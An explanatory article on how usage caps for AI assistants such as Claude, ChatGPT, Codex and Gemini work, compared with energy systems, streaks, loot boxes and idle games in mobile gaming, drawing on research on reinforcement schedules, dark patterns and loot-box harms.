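# Usage Caps on AI Assistants and Compulsive Use: The Comparison with Mobile Games, Idle Games and Slot Machines

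## How do limits on AI assistants work, and why do they exist?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks in response to instructions in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. All three companies offer a free version and several subscription tiers, with more use included at higher monthly prices. The subscriptions have usage caps, which limit how much a subscriber can use the product in a given period. A subscriber who uses up the allowance must wait for a reset, when it refills, or pay for more.

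Users and critics have compared usage caps on AI assistants to mobile games in which a player who runs out of energy must wait or pay to continue. Some also liken prompting an AI to pulling the lever of a slot machine. They worry that such products encourage compulsive use. Testing the comparison requires some detail about the caps, starting with what counts toward them.

### What the meter counts

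A daily message quota makes sense as long as each message takes about the same amount of computing. That stopped being true with coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps after one instruction. A single message to Codex can ask for a spelling correction or for hours of work on a large program.

Providers have therefore moved towards measuring the work. The usual unit is the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. For business customers, OpenAI converts tokens into credits with a formula that covers the text a model reads (input), the text it writes (output), and text it has read recently and can fetch from a temporary store (cached input):

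credits = (input tokens × input rate + cached tokens × cached rate + output tokens × output rate) ÷ 1,000,000

The three rates are 50, 2.5 and 250 credits for the model GPT-6.1 Sol, and 250, 25 and 1,250 for the larger GPT-6 Astra. Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, estimates that a small bug fix involves reading about 50,000 tokens and writing 5,000. With nothing cached, that job would use 3.75 credits on Sol and 18.75 on Astra, five times as many.

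The formula also explains why the fortieth message in a conversation can use far more tokens than the first, even when both are the same length. According to Anthropic's *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code*, every turn sends the model the entire conversation so far, any project files it has read, and the new prompt. If each exchange adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads roughly 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,000 on the second, and so on. The total is 55,000 tokens over ten turns and 820,000 over forty, about fifteen times as many for four times the messages.

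Caching makes long conversations much less expensive to process, since OpenAI charges a twentieth of its normal input rate for cached input on GPT-6.1 Sol. But Anthropic warns that the first message after a break in a long conversation can use much more of the allowance, presumably because the stored copy has expired. It advises starting a new conversation for unrelated work.

### From the first message to the notice

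Claude Pro, which Anthropic sells for $20 a month, limits use in five-hour session windows, each with its own allowance. A window opens with the subscriber's first message, so if they send it at nine in the morning, Anthropic refills the allowance in full at two in the afternoon. Each message uses an amount that depends on the length of the conversation, the model and the features in use. Chat on the website and work in Claude Code count towards the same total. Anthropic tells its government customers that an answer counts even if the user cancels it halfway.

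The same messages also count towards a weekly cap. Unlike the session window, this cap resets on a fixed day and hour that Anthropic assigns to each account, regardless of when the subscriber starts work. Work stops when either limit is reached, so someone who uses up several session windows early in the week may reach the weekly cap and be unable to use the next window.

Some plans also cap the use of particular models. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes a separate weekly limit on the $100 tier for Fable, one of the company's most powerful models. OpenAI also sets limits for individual models, and a subscriber who reaches the limit for one model can switch to another.

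A settings page shows how much of each allowance has been used and when it resets. Providers differ in what happens when the allowance runs out. Claude accepts no new messages until the reset, unless the subscriber has arranged to pay for extra use. Codex can finish the turn it is working on, within fair-use limits, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. 9to5Google's *Gemini app now has compute-based usage limits* reported that Google planned to move Gemini users who reach the cap on the biggest models to smaller, faster ones.

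At that point the subscriber can wait, which costs nothing, upgrade to a plan whose limits apply right away, or buy credits, which are prepaid units for continuing after the included allowance is spent. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, work then continues at the per-token prices that software developers pay, until the balance runs out or spending reaches the monthly limit. The subscriber can set that limit or have none, and can turn on automatic purchases that top up the balance whenever it falls below a set level. Buying credits does not bring the next reset any closer, but Anthropic and OpenAI both have early resets that some subscribers can apply when they choose.

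### What the plans include

In the table below, the terms for Anthropic and GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, come from the companies themselves. Morph compiled the ChatGPT figures from OpenAI's pricing page, and 9to5Google (2026) reported Google's prices. Google confirms its five-hour refresh and weekly limit.

| Plan | Monthly price (US) | Allowance | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
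| Claude Pro | $20 | Five-hour window and weekly cap | November 2026, Anthropic |
| Claude Max | $100 | Five times Pro in both periods; separate weekly cap for Fable | Late 2026, Anthropic |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Five-hour window and weekly cap | October 2026, Morph |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Weekly cap, no five-hour window | October 2026, Morph |
| Google AI Plus | $7.99 | Twice the free plan; five-hour window and weekly cap | May 2026, 9to5Google |
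| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Four times the free plan; same periods | May 2026, 9to5Google |
| Google AI Ultra | $100 or $200 | Five or twenty times AI Pro; same periods | May 2026, 9to5Google |
| GitHub Copilot, individual plans | Depends on tier | Monthly credits worth $0.01 each | June 2026, GitHub |

Most of these plans are described relative to one another, which gives a buyer little idea of how much work any of them will cover. OpenAI does publish estimates for a five-hour window, but the ranges are wide. It expects a standard business seat to cover 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra, or 15 to 150 to GPT-6.1 Sol. Morph attributes the spread to the size of the job. Someone asking for one-line fixes will get close to the maximum number of messages, while someone running an agent that reads thirty files and writes ten will get close to the minimum. Morph found no published numbers for the weekly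 cap.

Copilot is the exception, because its credits have a fixed price. Each plan also has a monthly allowance, with no five-hour reset. A subscriber who wants more sets a budget for extra spending and pays at the end of the month (GitHub, 2026).

### Why providers set limits

AI assistants have usage limits mainly because each answer costs money to produce. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, contrasts AI with ordinary online software, where serving one more customer costs almost nothing and a flat fee works well. Every use of an AI model requires expensive computing, and some customers use orders of magnitude more than others. Gupta examined the public pricing of companies on the Forbes AI 50 list in September 2026. Of the 29 products with visible prices, 16 combined a subscription with a usage quota. Another 23 published no prices, so the share across the whole industry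 could differ, but the limits set by Anthropic and OpenAI are not unusual.

GitHub made the same argument when it abandoned its older system of "premium requests". ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the GitHub Copilot pricing changes* reported that GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, complained that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a user the same amount. OpenAI puts the average price of Codex at $100 to $200 per developer per month, which is five to ten times the price of Plus. That is what customers pay, not what the computing costs OpenAI, and developers at firms may well use Codex more than the typical Plus subscriber does.

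A provider can limit its total costs with a weekly cap. The five-hour window spreads use across the week. If everyone could use a week's allowance on Monday morning, the provider would need enough computers to serve them all at once. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex and ChatGPT at OpenAI, gave this reason in an August 2026 statement quoted by Mendes in *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*. Sottiaux argued that smoothing the load lets OpenAI keep the weekly allowance generous. Sottiaux's second reason was that newer and more casual users "accidentally eat through" a week's allowance and are then confused.

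OpenAI did not apply the restored window to its Pro plans, even though they have larger allowances. This fits the second reason better than the first. It could also fit the first if there are few Pro subscribers, but OpenAI gave no figures.

In a 2025 email to subscribers, Anthropic blamed strain on its systems partly on people who shared accounts or resold access, and partly on people who left Claude running in the background all day and night. The Hacker News user thebestmoshe posted the text in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*. Account sharing breaks Anthropic's rules, while running an agent all day is simply more use than a flat fee is meant to cover. A limit that resets every five hours does little to stop constant use, because a program can start again after each reset.

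These explanations all come from the companies, and outsiders cannot easily check them against real figures for load or cost. They are consistent with how the caps work, but they do not rule out commercial motives, since the moment a cap stops a subscriber mid-task is a good time to sell an upgrade.

### How the caps have changed

In an email, Anthropic announced weekly caps starting on 28 August 2025, in addition to the existing five-hour limit. The company expected the caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It told users of the Max plan with five times the Pro allowance that most of them could expect 140 to 280 hours a week with the model Sonnet 4 and 15 to 35 hours with the more expensive Opus 4. One commenter on Hacker News was struck that the share affected could be as high as 5%, since the figure in such announcements is usually below 1%.

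Google and GitHub changed how they limit usage within weeks of each other in 2026. In May, Google replaced Gemini's daily prompt limit with an allowance based on computing use. Users complained that they were hitting the limits too quickly, and about a week later Google capped how much of the allowance a single Gemini 3.1 Pro prompt could consume, according to 9to5Google's *Google adjusts Gemini’s new usage limits in response to complaints* (2026). GitHub's credits took effect for all Copilot plans on 1 June.

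OpenAI, by contrast, suspended the five-hour window for Plus, Business and Pro on 12 July 2026, according to Morph, but kept the weekly cap. Gangwar (2026) noted in *Bad news* that the suspension followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI restored the window for Plus on 25 August.

Anthropic's change that September was disputed because it could be presented as either an increase or a cut. In May the company had begun a temporary promotion that raised the weekly cap for Claude Code by 50%. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) gives an end date of 19 August, which the company later moved to 14 September. On 29 August it announced that it would permanently raise the standard weekly limits by 25%, starting on the day the promotion ended. If the old standard was 100, subscribers had 150 during the promotion and would now get 125. That is 25% above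 the old standard, but subscribers would have noticed the drop of about 17% from the day before. The AI Downside's *Claude Code’s ‘25% Bigger’ Weekly Limits Are a 17% Cut* (2026) objected to the order in which Anthropic presented the two numbers. Anthropic deleted its first post and published another that stated the 17% reduction outright.

The latest change, in December 2026, merged paid users' ChatGPT and Codex allowances, as Keverenge (2026) had explained in advance in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*. Before then, a subscriber who used up Codex could keep working through hard questions in ordinary ChatGPT. Instant chat, the quick mode for everyday conversation, does not count towards the shared allowance. OpenAI predicted in *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* that most users would not have to wait for resets more often than before.

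Users still complained immediately. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* takes its title from a Plus subscriber who had used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in that time. But OpenAI had also just corrected what Sottiaux described as a "billing mistake" in how it counted use of its newest model, GPT-6.2, which could make users reach their limit up to 40% faster. The early complaints are therefore weak evidence about the effect of the merger itself.

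### Heavy use, habit and compulsive use

Reaching a cap is a sign of heavy use, but not necessarily of habit or compulsion. In the discussion that thebestmoshe started, one developer described running Claude Code almost entirely overnight and checking the results in the morning, which uses many tokens while the person is asleep. A habit is a settled routine that someone would miss. Another commenter was nervous about losing Claude for a week, but expected to feel the same about losing a favourite tool for searching files. Use is compulsive when a person has trouble controlling it and continues despite harm to sleep, work, health or relationships. Researchers often use the broader term "problematic use", which covers harm or loss of control without a clinical diagnosis. A developer can hit the weekly cap every Thursday and have no such trouble. Because OpenAI leaves Instant chat out of the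 allowance, someone who uses it to talk to ChatGPT until four every morning may never see a limit notice.

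## How do mobile and idle games bring players back?

For years before AI companies introduced usage caps, free mobile games limited how much people could play. Critics suspect that these limits bring players back more than they keep them away, because the limits set when the next reward arrives. The idea that the timing of rewards shapes behaviour comes from laboratory experiments on animals.

### The timing of rewards

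In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner reported years of experiments, mostly with pigeons that pecked a disc for grain. They varied the rule for which pecks brought food, known as a reinforcement schedule, and each schedule produced its own pattern of pecking. The table below lists the four basic schedules, plus the case in which food arrives regardless of what the animal does.

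| Schedule | What brings the reward | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every 50th action, for example | Fast bursts, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | An action after an unpredictable number of attempts | Fast and steady, and slow to fade when rewards stop |
| Fixed interval | The first action after a set time | Little at first, then more and more as the time approaches |
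| Variable interval | The first action after an unpredictable time | Slow, steady checking |
| Free rewards | Nothing, since the reward comes anyway | Usually less effort, sometimes odd rituals |

On a ratio schedule, a pigeon that pecks twice as fast eats twice as often. It has less reason to hurry on an interval schedule, because extra pecks before the time is up earn nothing. People associate slot machines with the variable-ratio schedule. Any pull might pay, so a gambler never reaches an obvious point to stop.

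Skinner observed the rituals in a 1948 experiment in which he fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did. Most of the birds began repeating a movement, such as turning in circles. Skinner thought they behaved as if the movement produced the food, though later researchers disputed this.

A pigeon on a fixed-interval schedule has to guess when the time is up, while a player who sees a countdown can put the phone away and come back at the right minute. The animal results are therefore only a rough guide to what players do.

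### Lives and crops

Candy Crush Saga is a puzzle game in which players line up matching sweets to complete each level in a fixed number of moves. They start with five lives and lose one each time they fail. One life refills every 30 minutes, according to a Digital Trends guide that also explained how to skip the wait by setting the phone's clock forward. A full set therefore takes two and a half hours to refill (GameProShop, *Get More Lives on Candy Crush*).

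In an energy system, actions spend a resource that refills with time or payment. Suppose a player starts with five lives, lost lives return one at a time every half hour, and each level takes five minutes. Someone who fails five levels in a row runs out of lives after 25 minutes. The life they lost first returns ten minutes later, and after that they get one attempt every half hour. But a player who keeps winning loses no lives and can play all evening.

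Like free rewards, lives arrive whether or not anyone is playing, but they stop accumulating at five. Eight hours of sleep is long enough to refill 16 lives, so a player who goes to bed with none wakes up with five and has missed out on 11. To collect every life, they would have to return at least every two and a half hours, day and night. Few people will try, but any long absence means a small loss of lives.

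Players lost more by staying away from FarmVille, a farming game on Facebook. They planted crops that took a set amount of real time to ripen, and most crops withered if nobody harvested them within about a day. Zagal, Björk and Lewis (2013), in *Dark Patterns in the Design of Games*, call this "playing by appointment". They object to the withering, not the growing time, because it obliges players to arrange their day around the game. Some animal experiments also make a reward available only for a short time, which psychologists call a limited hold.

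Zagal and his co-authors count playing by appointment as a dark pattern, which they define as a mechanic that designers use intentionally to give players a negative experience, without their consent and against their best interests. The consent condition excludes PainStation, a game that gives players electric shocks, because people choose to play it. The best-interests condition excludes tricks meant for the player's enjoyment, such as the fake messages about deleted save files in the horror game Eternal Darkness.

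Under this definition, the same mechanic can be dark in one game and harmless in another. Some Pokémon appear only at night, but players can finish the game without them, so nobody has to play at night. A mechanic also stops being dark once players understand how it works on them and accept it. Zagal and colleagues exclude gambling for this reason, since a gambler has presumably made an informed decision. Their definition therefore covers strawberries that wither but not slot machines, so the label does not measure harm. They compiled their list by analysing games, designers' advice and players' reactions, and did not measure effects on players.

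### Paying to skip, and asking friends

*Level Up or Game Over* (2024), a study of deceptive tactics in mobile games, uses the term "artificial obstacles" for features that slow players down unless they put in more time or money. The city-building game SimCity Social used them aggressively. Players used energy to collect what their city produced, and the city grew faster than their maximum energy did. Zagal and colleagues point out that players who did well could do less and less in each session, and had to pay for energy or wait longer to play as they had at the start.

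*Pay to (Not) Play* (Lundy, Raman and colleagues, 2023) reports that only about 3.5% of mobile players spend any money in a game. Most of those spend $1 to $5 a month, and together they bring in less than 15% of revenue. Most of the money comes from "whales", who spend more than $25 a month on average and make up less than 15% of buyers. This seems at odds with designers' usual claim that they want happy players, because charging less to skip a wait would let more people avoid it.

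Lundy and colleagues explain the high prices with an economic model in which players value an achievement partly because it is hard to get. In the strategy game Clash of Clans, reaching Town Hall Level 12 takes two years and two days of timers, which would mean little if anyone could skip them for a few cents. In the model, finishing a task is worth v(p) to players when a skip costs p. Each player also has a patience score, γ, between 0 and 1, which is the share of that value left after the wait. The player chooses the better of two outcomes:

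value of waiting = γ × v(p)

value of paying = v(p) − p

Suppose a skip costs $3 and finishing is worth $10. A patient player with a score of 0.9 gets $9 by waiting and $7 by paying, so they wait. An impatient player with a score of 0.5 gets $5 by waiting and $7 by paying, so they pay. Now suppose the price falls to 50 cents, and this makes the achievement so ordinary that it is worth only $2. The patient player still waits and gets $1.80, the impatient player still pays and gets $1.50, and both are worse off.

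It is unclear whether real players lose that much enjoyment when skips get cheaper. Lundy and colleagues show that high prices, high revenue and contented players can go together, but they did not measure players' contentment. They also quote Eino Joas, then the lead on Clash of Clans, who said that "retention always trumps monetization". A player who stays for two years can pay many times, so even a designer who cares only about money has good reason to keep people playing.

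Players who don't want to pay can often ask friends for help instead. In the sequel Candy Crush Friends Saga, they can request lives whenever they have fewer than five, according to *How do lives work* by King, which makes the games. Zagal and colleagues quote a FarmVille player who found it almost impossible to advance without paying or having at least eight friends as "neighbors". The player's mother had joined because a friend needed a neighbour, and then recruited her husband, two sisters, her child and her child's fiancée. Soon they were all planning their days around the harvest and recruiting friends of their own. People who joined as a favour have to find others in turn, which is why Zagal and colleagues call this a social pyramid scheme, and anyone who quits lets down a friend.

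### Streaks and random prizes

Daily streaks reward players for returning on consecutive days. The idle game Electric Rubber 2, for example, gives them bonuses that speed up their progress. If a missed day resets the streak to zero, players have more to lose the longer the streak lasts. A player who misses day 100 loses 99 days of effort, compared with two days for a player who misses day 3.

Some mobile games draw on the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it. *Playing to Pay* (2025), a study of Korean mobile games, found that the games use players' past investments of time, items and achievements to keep them playing. Designers also use sunk costs to sell things, and spending gives players another reason to stay. In one example from the study, first-time buyers got a generous bonus, which dropped to 13% extra after the first purchase.

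Loot boxes are digital containers with random contents, which players can earn or buy. A box may hold a powerful weapon, a new costume or something nearly worthless. Designers often award prizes on a variable-ratio schedule, so loot boxes are the mechanic closest to gambling. Some games also let players sell their prizes for real money. *Meta-Analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box* (Garea, Drummond and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which more than 90% of the people who sold such items got back less than they had paid for the box.

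### Games that play themselves

Idle games progress while the player waits or is away. In Cookie Clicker, which made the genre popular in 2013, each click on a picture of a cookie bakes one cookie. The player spends cookies on characters and buildings that bake more cookies automatically, then spends those cookies on still more production. Growth can be very fast. In AdVenture Capitalist, players begin with a lemonade stand, and a researcher who tested the game was making $390 of play money a second within ten minutes.

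*Playing to Wait* (2018), by Alharthi, Alsaedi and colleagues, sorts idle games into types. The team played 66 idle games and ten others for comparison, and took notes on how each one worked. They found a common rhythm in which each purchase raises the price of the next, so the player soon can't afford anything. Resources build up while the player is away, and the player returns to many more choices than before. Collecting these resources at the start of each visit is a reliable reward for returning, and the reward grows with the length of the absence.

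Alharthi and colleagues describe a spectrum of interaction that runs from clicker games, which need frequent clicks or taps, to zero-player games such as Progress Quest, in which the player creates a character and then only watches. Many games move along this spectrum, with frantic clicking at first and long waits later.

Most games in which players build up an economy fall under the taxonomy's category of incremental games. Cookie Clicker is one of the simplest, with a single resource. Kittens Game has many, and shows players how long each will take to reach its limit. Others let players build generators that produce more generators, or share resources with other people. Many let players erase all their progress in exchange for a permanent bonus that speeds up the next round. Incremental games have no final defeat, and people may keep one going for years.

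Alharthi and colleagues see an important difference between idle games and FarmVille. In FarmVille, waiting is a penalty that players try to avoid by paying or asking for help. In an idle game, waiting is part of play, and someone who stays away too long misses new resources but usually keeps what they have. Expert players spend more time waiting than beginners do. However, "minor or no penalty for not returning" is one of the team's criteria for an idle game, so the contrast is partly true by definition.

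In 2010 the game designer Ian Bogost released Cow Clicker, a satire of Facebook games that became a hit. Players could click a cartoon cow once every six hours and got a point each time.

Newer games in the genre are often more exploitative. Buergi's *Idle Games* describes a "cozy genre turned exploitative". Lundy and colleagues report that games made up entirely of timers and paid skips earned more than $3 billion in 2021.

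### Evidence of harm from loot boxes

Researchers have studied loot boxes far more than any other mechanic described here. *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) reports a survey of 7,422 players in which those with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes. Problem gambling severity accounted for 5.4% of the variation in loot box spending, against 0.4% for other purchases in games. The volunteers knew what the survey was about, which may have attracted people with strong views or bad experiences. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) avoided this problem by surveying 1,172 players who did not know the aim, and the figure for loot boxes was almost the same, at 5.1%.

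Garea and colleagues combined 15 studies with 16,229 participants and found an average correlation of 0.26 between loot-box spending and gambling symptoms, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is small to moderate, and means the two measures share about 7% of their variation. The correlation varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average may not apply to any particular group of players. Seven studies gave a similar correlation, 0.25, between loot-box spending and excessive gaming. A second review, *Loot boxes, problem gambling and problem video gaming* (2021), put the correlations at 0.27 for problem gambling and 0.40 for problem video gaming.

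The link between loot boxes and gambling is well established, but its cause is unclear because all 15 studies in the meta-analysis measured spending and gambling at the same time. Loot boxes might lead people into gambling, people who already gamble might enjoy loot boxes, or a third factor, such as a taste for risk, might explain both. In a survey covered by PsyPost's *Buying video game loot boxes linked to higher rates of problem gambling*, buyers also reported more depression, substance abuse and excessive online shopping. That would fit a general vulnerability, although the survey cannot show which problem came first. Random prizes may also matter less than the first large survey suggested. *The associations between autistic characteristics and microtransaction spending* found that gambling symptoms had a correlation of 0.34 with loot-box spending and 0.25 with ordinary purchases in games,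 a much smaller gap than in that survey.

Following people over time helps test for causation, since a cause has to come before its effect. *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) followed up 54 young adults six months after they had said they did not currently gamble, and found that seven now did. Those who had spent more on loot boxes were not significantly more likely to be among the seven, but they did spend significantly more on gambling. The link with taking up gambling did appear when the team used data from an earlier, larger study by two of them as a starting point, so much of its strength comes from the older data. Also, 35 of the 83 people in the original non-gambling group had gambled at some point, so some of the seven may have been returning to gambling.

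The evidence is more consistent for adolescents than for adults. The review *Scrutinizing the Gateway Relationship Between Gaming and Gambling Disorder* covers five long-term studies of adolescents, all of which found that early exposure to things like loot boxes or gambling advertisements predicted later gambling problems. Among adults, two studies found this and two did not.

The removal of loot boxes from Heroes of the Storm was closer to an experiment. Problem gamblers spent significantly less in the game afterward, according to *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*. This weakens the argument that they simply overspend on everything in games. But some of the results were no longer significant under a stricter statistical test, and lower spending in one game does not mean that anyone's gambling problem improved.

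Researchers also disagree about wider effects on mental health. Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022) surveyed 2,728 players and reported the finding in their title, *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*. *Loot box spending is associated with greater distress* reanalysed this survey and another, and found more distress among people who spent a larger share of their disposable income on loot boxes. This is plausible, since $50 means much more to someone with $100 to spare than to someone with $2,000.

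### Near misses, waits and streaks

A near miss is a loss that comes close to a win, such as two jackpot symbols and a third just off the line. In an experiment with 40 volunteers, *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* found that people disliked near misses but were more eager to keep playing after them. Similarly, Candy Crush players who almost complete a level see how many sweets they still needed, while those who were far from finishing see only that they are out of moves.

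*The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth* (Larche, Musielak and Dixon, 2016) tested these messages on 60 student players and had usable data from nearly all of them. The students played about eight games each and rated their feelings after every one. Near misses were more frustrating than ordinary losses and produced a stronger urge to continue. The paper calls the effects "profound", but its statistics imply a difference in urge of only about 0.4 points on a scale from 2 to 14, at the edge of statistical significance, and a difference in frustration of about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale.

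Larche and colleagues found that winning at Candy Crush did not produce a stronger urge to keep playing than losing did. This is a problem for explanations that compare the appeal of the game's unpredictable wins to that of a slot machine's. They suggest that completing a level may be a natural point to stop. They did not measure whether anyone played for longer after a near miss. They also suggest that a frustrated, locked-out player might be more willing to pay, which is reasonable, but the experiment could not test this because they had switched off the lock-out that follows when lives run out.

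Researchers have studied energy systems, withering crops and daily streaks far less than loot boxes. The case against these features rests mainly on analysis of their design and on players' complaints. *Busy doing nothing?* (Cutting, Gundry and Cairns, 2019) surveyed 1,972 players of Neko Atsume, an idle game in which people put out food and toys and check later to see which cats have visited. It found that how often people checked the game was a separate part of their involvement from how long they played, and it suggests thinking of checking as a habit. Such a habit may be entirely pleasant, so the survey is not evidence of harm.

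### Limits that end a session

Designers can reply that an energy system also makes people stop. *Eliminating Energy*, an article on the game-design blog Mobile Free to Play, treats energy as a way to pace players. According to the article, games such as Words With Friends don't need to limit play because other players supply the content, but a designer who has to build every level may want people to get through them more slowly. World of Warcraft, another of the article's examples, gives characters extra experience after time away, which is easier to like than a penalty for playing too long, even if characters earn the same experience either way.

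Some players also see a pause as a suggestion to rest. A contributor to the fan-written Candy Crush Saga Wiki, for example, interprets the day-long gaps between some events as King's way of telling players to take a break. Running out of lives after 25 minutes also gives a player a reason to put the phone down, which a slot machine never does while the player has money left to bet.

Limiting how long people play each day can be good for a game's business. *User Longevity and Engagement in Mobile Multiplayer Sports Management Games* (2017) assumes that players, on average, spend a fixed total number of hours on a given type of game before they quit. If that total is 30 hours, someone who plays two hours a day will leave after 15 days, while someone limited to half an hour a day will stay for 60. The total playing time is the same, but the second player has four times as many days on which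 to form a habit or buy something.

Players can also pay to lift the limit, which they can't do with China's legal limits on children's playing time. Members of Microsoft's rewards scheme can use points to get its *Candy Crush Gift Card*, which comes with 48 hours of unlimited lives. An energy system may well help a casual player stop, but it helps much less when a player badly wants to continue and is willing to pay.

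## Which of these game mechanics appear in AI usage limits?

A usage cap fits the definition of an energy system because using the assistant depletes an allowance that refills with time or payment. Several other game mechanics also have counterparts, mostly in the early resets that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. The table compares each mechanic with its counterpart.

| Game mechanic | Counterpart in AI limits | What brings the reward | How close |
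|---|---|---|---|
| Lives that refill with time | Five-hour window and weekly cap | The clock, at a time the user can look up | Very close |
| A maximum number of lives | Unused allowance does not carry over | Nothing extra for a longer wait | Very close |
| Paying to skip a wait | Instant resets, credits and upgrades | Payment | Very close |
| Asking friends for lives | Resets for inviting new users | The friend's first use of the product | Partial |
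| Daily streaks | Extra resets for long-standing subscribers | Months since the first bill | Weak, since a missed day costs nothing |
| Loot boxes | Surprise resets for everyone | The provider's decision, whatever the user does | Weak, since only the timing is random |
| Limited-time events | Temporary access to a model, and resets that expire | Use before a deadline | Close |
| Crops that ripen and wither | Coding agents that finish while the user is away | The first look after the work is done | Partial, since finished work keeps |

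### Refills on a timer

Lives in Candy Crush come back one at a time, while Claude refills a whole session allowance at once. The search assistant Perplexity is closer to the game, restoring each search credit 24 hours after the subscriber used it, according to Amit in *Reset Windows Are Product Design*. Amit argues that each design shapes users' habits differently. A five-hour window encourages short bursts of hard work, Perplexity's separate timers encourage steady use, and a weekly quota encourages people to save up jobs and run them together. This is one heavy user's reasoning, without data on what other subscribers do.

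A timed refill is a free, predictable reward, like a life in Candy Crush. A subscriber whose allowance returns at two o'clock has a good reason to come back then, but no reason to check earlier.

The meter is harsher than a set of lives in one way, because Candy Crush players keep their lives when they win, whereas an AI user spends tokens even when a task succeeds. In *From AI IDE to Turn-Based Survival Game*, a post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber complained of pressing "retry" up to eight times to get one task through, which used up the quota and led to a six-day lockout. The subscriber wrote, "If I wanted that experience, I'd go play a mobile game."

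### Is it worth catching every window?

A week has 168 hours, enough for 33.6 five-hour windows. Nobody can start them all without getting up at night. Someone who is awake from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. can start windows at 7 a.m., noon, 5 p.m. and 10 p.m., which makes 28 a week. The last window each day runs out while they are asleep.

If the session window were the only limit, every missed window would be a loss, like the lives that a sleeping Candy Crush player fails to collect. The weekly cap removes most of that loss. Anthropic does not publish how many full windows its weekly cap covers, but suppose it covers ten. A subscriber could then miss 18 of the 28 possible windows and still use the full weekly allowance.

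The actual number of full windows allowed per week changes from time to time. Anthropic raised the weekly cap for Claude Code by 50% in May 2026 but left the five-hour limit alone, so a cap of ten full windows would have become 15, still far below 28.

A subscriber who skips a window loses allowance only if the windows left before the weekly reset are then too few to use up what remains of the weekly allowance. At the start of the week, they can start 28 windows and have enough allowance to fill 10, so they can skip 18 without losing any. But someone who takes the first five days off can start only eight windows and still has ten windows' worth of allowance. They will lose two windows' worth even if they use all eight fully, and another for each one they miss.

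A person who works only from nine to five, Monday to Friday, has no spare windows either. They can start one at nine and another at two each day, exactly ten a week. This matters only to someone who uses up every window. People who pay for the most expensive plans often have no windows, since ChatGPT Pro has only a weekly cap and Anthropic exempts verified accounts on its Ultra plan from the five-hour limit.

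Because a window opens with the first message, it can also help to send one before starting work. Someone who uses up an allowance in two hours of hard work and starts at nine will run out at eleven, wait until two, and run out again at four, with no refill before they go home at five. They get four hours of work with Claude. If they instead send a short message at six in the morning, that window ends at eleven, just as they run out, so they can keep working until one. The next refill comes at four and gives them a fifth hour.

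The extra hour counts toward the weekly cap. With a cap of ten full windows, the early riser uses two and a half windows a day and runs out after four days, while the other person uses two a day and runs out after five. Both get 20 hours in the week. The early message is useful before a deadline or for an uninterrupted morning, but it does not increase the weekly total for someone who reaches the cap. Someone who never reaches the cap does gain the extra hour, and so has a real reason to open the app at six.

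### Resets out of the blue

OpenAI sometimes refills everyone's Codex allowance without warning. Sottiaux, the head of Codex, usually announces the refills on the social network X. In an interview covered by 爱范儿's *重置额度之神Tibo，剧透了Codex下一次大更新* (2026), he said he had a physical button for refilling allowances and could press it himself when users deserved compensation.

Codex Resets, an independent website that tracks these announcements, had counted 35 resets by July 2026. They came 8.9 days apart on average, but the longest gap was 67.7 days, so the average was a poor guide to when the next would come. Some resets made up for faults, such as a software change that drained allowances too quickly, and others marked growth. OpenAI gave users a reset to save for later when Codex and its sister product ChatGPT Work reached 7 million active users, and refilled everyone's allowance at 8 million and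 again at 9 million. Sottiaux also reset limits to celebrate a good week, in a post where he reminded himself not to do so for fun because "it costs money".

In October 2026 Sottiaux promised that his team would deliver either a clearly useful improvement or a full reset every day for the next 28 days. 新智元's *OpenAI立下28天军令状* (2026) compared the promise to the voucher a customer gets for a late food delivery. The daily log in Codex Resets' *Tibo’s 28-day Codex challenge* shows resets on six of the first 13 days. An AI-generated brief, DoNews' *OpenAI Codex团队‘28天更新挑战’圆满收官* (2026), reports resets on 14 of the 28 days.

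Visitors to the tracker could vote to applaud or dismiss each day's news. Applause made up between 80% and 97% of votes on the resets, but less than 30% on many of the improvements. One of the few improvements to score as well as the resets, at 87%, was a technical change that made allowances last longer.

A surprise reset is a free reward at an unpredictable time, but sending more prompts does not bring it closer. Subscribers receive it whether they have sent a hundred prompts that day or are on holiday. The nearest exception came on the second day of the challenge, when Sottiaux granted a reset because users had voted for one. Some users see manipulation in all this, and The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026) quotes a Hacker News commenter who believed that any product with a timer puts its users in a "Skinner's box". Resets differ from that box, where animals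 had to act to get food, and from slot machines, which pay only people who play.

Unpredictable timing may still encourage people to check their usage page or Sottiaux's posts. *限时28天！OpenAI承诺没新功能就重置，网友：只想要Opus* (henry, 2026) ended with the wish that people could pay less attention to those posts once the 28 days were over. There is also a tracker, which suggests that some users were watching closely, but not how many or how often.

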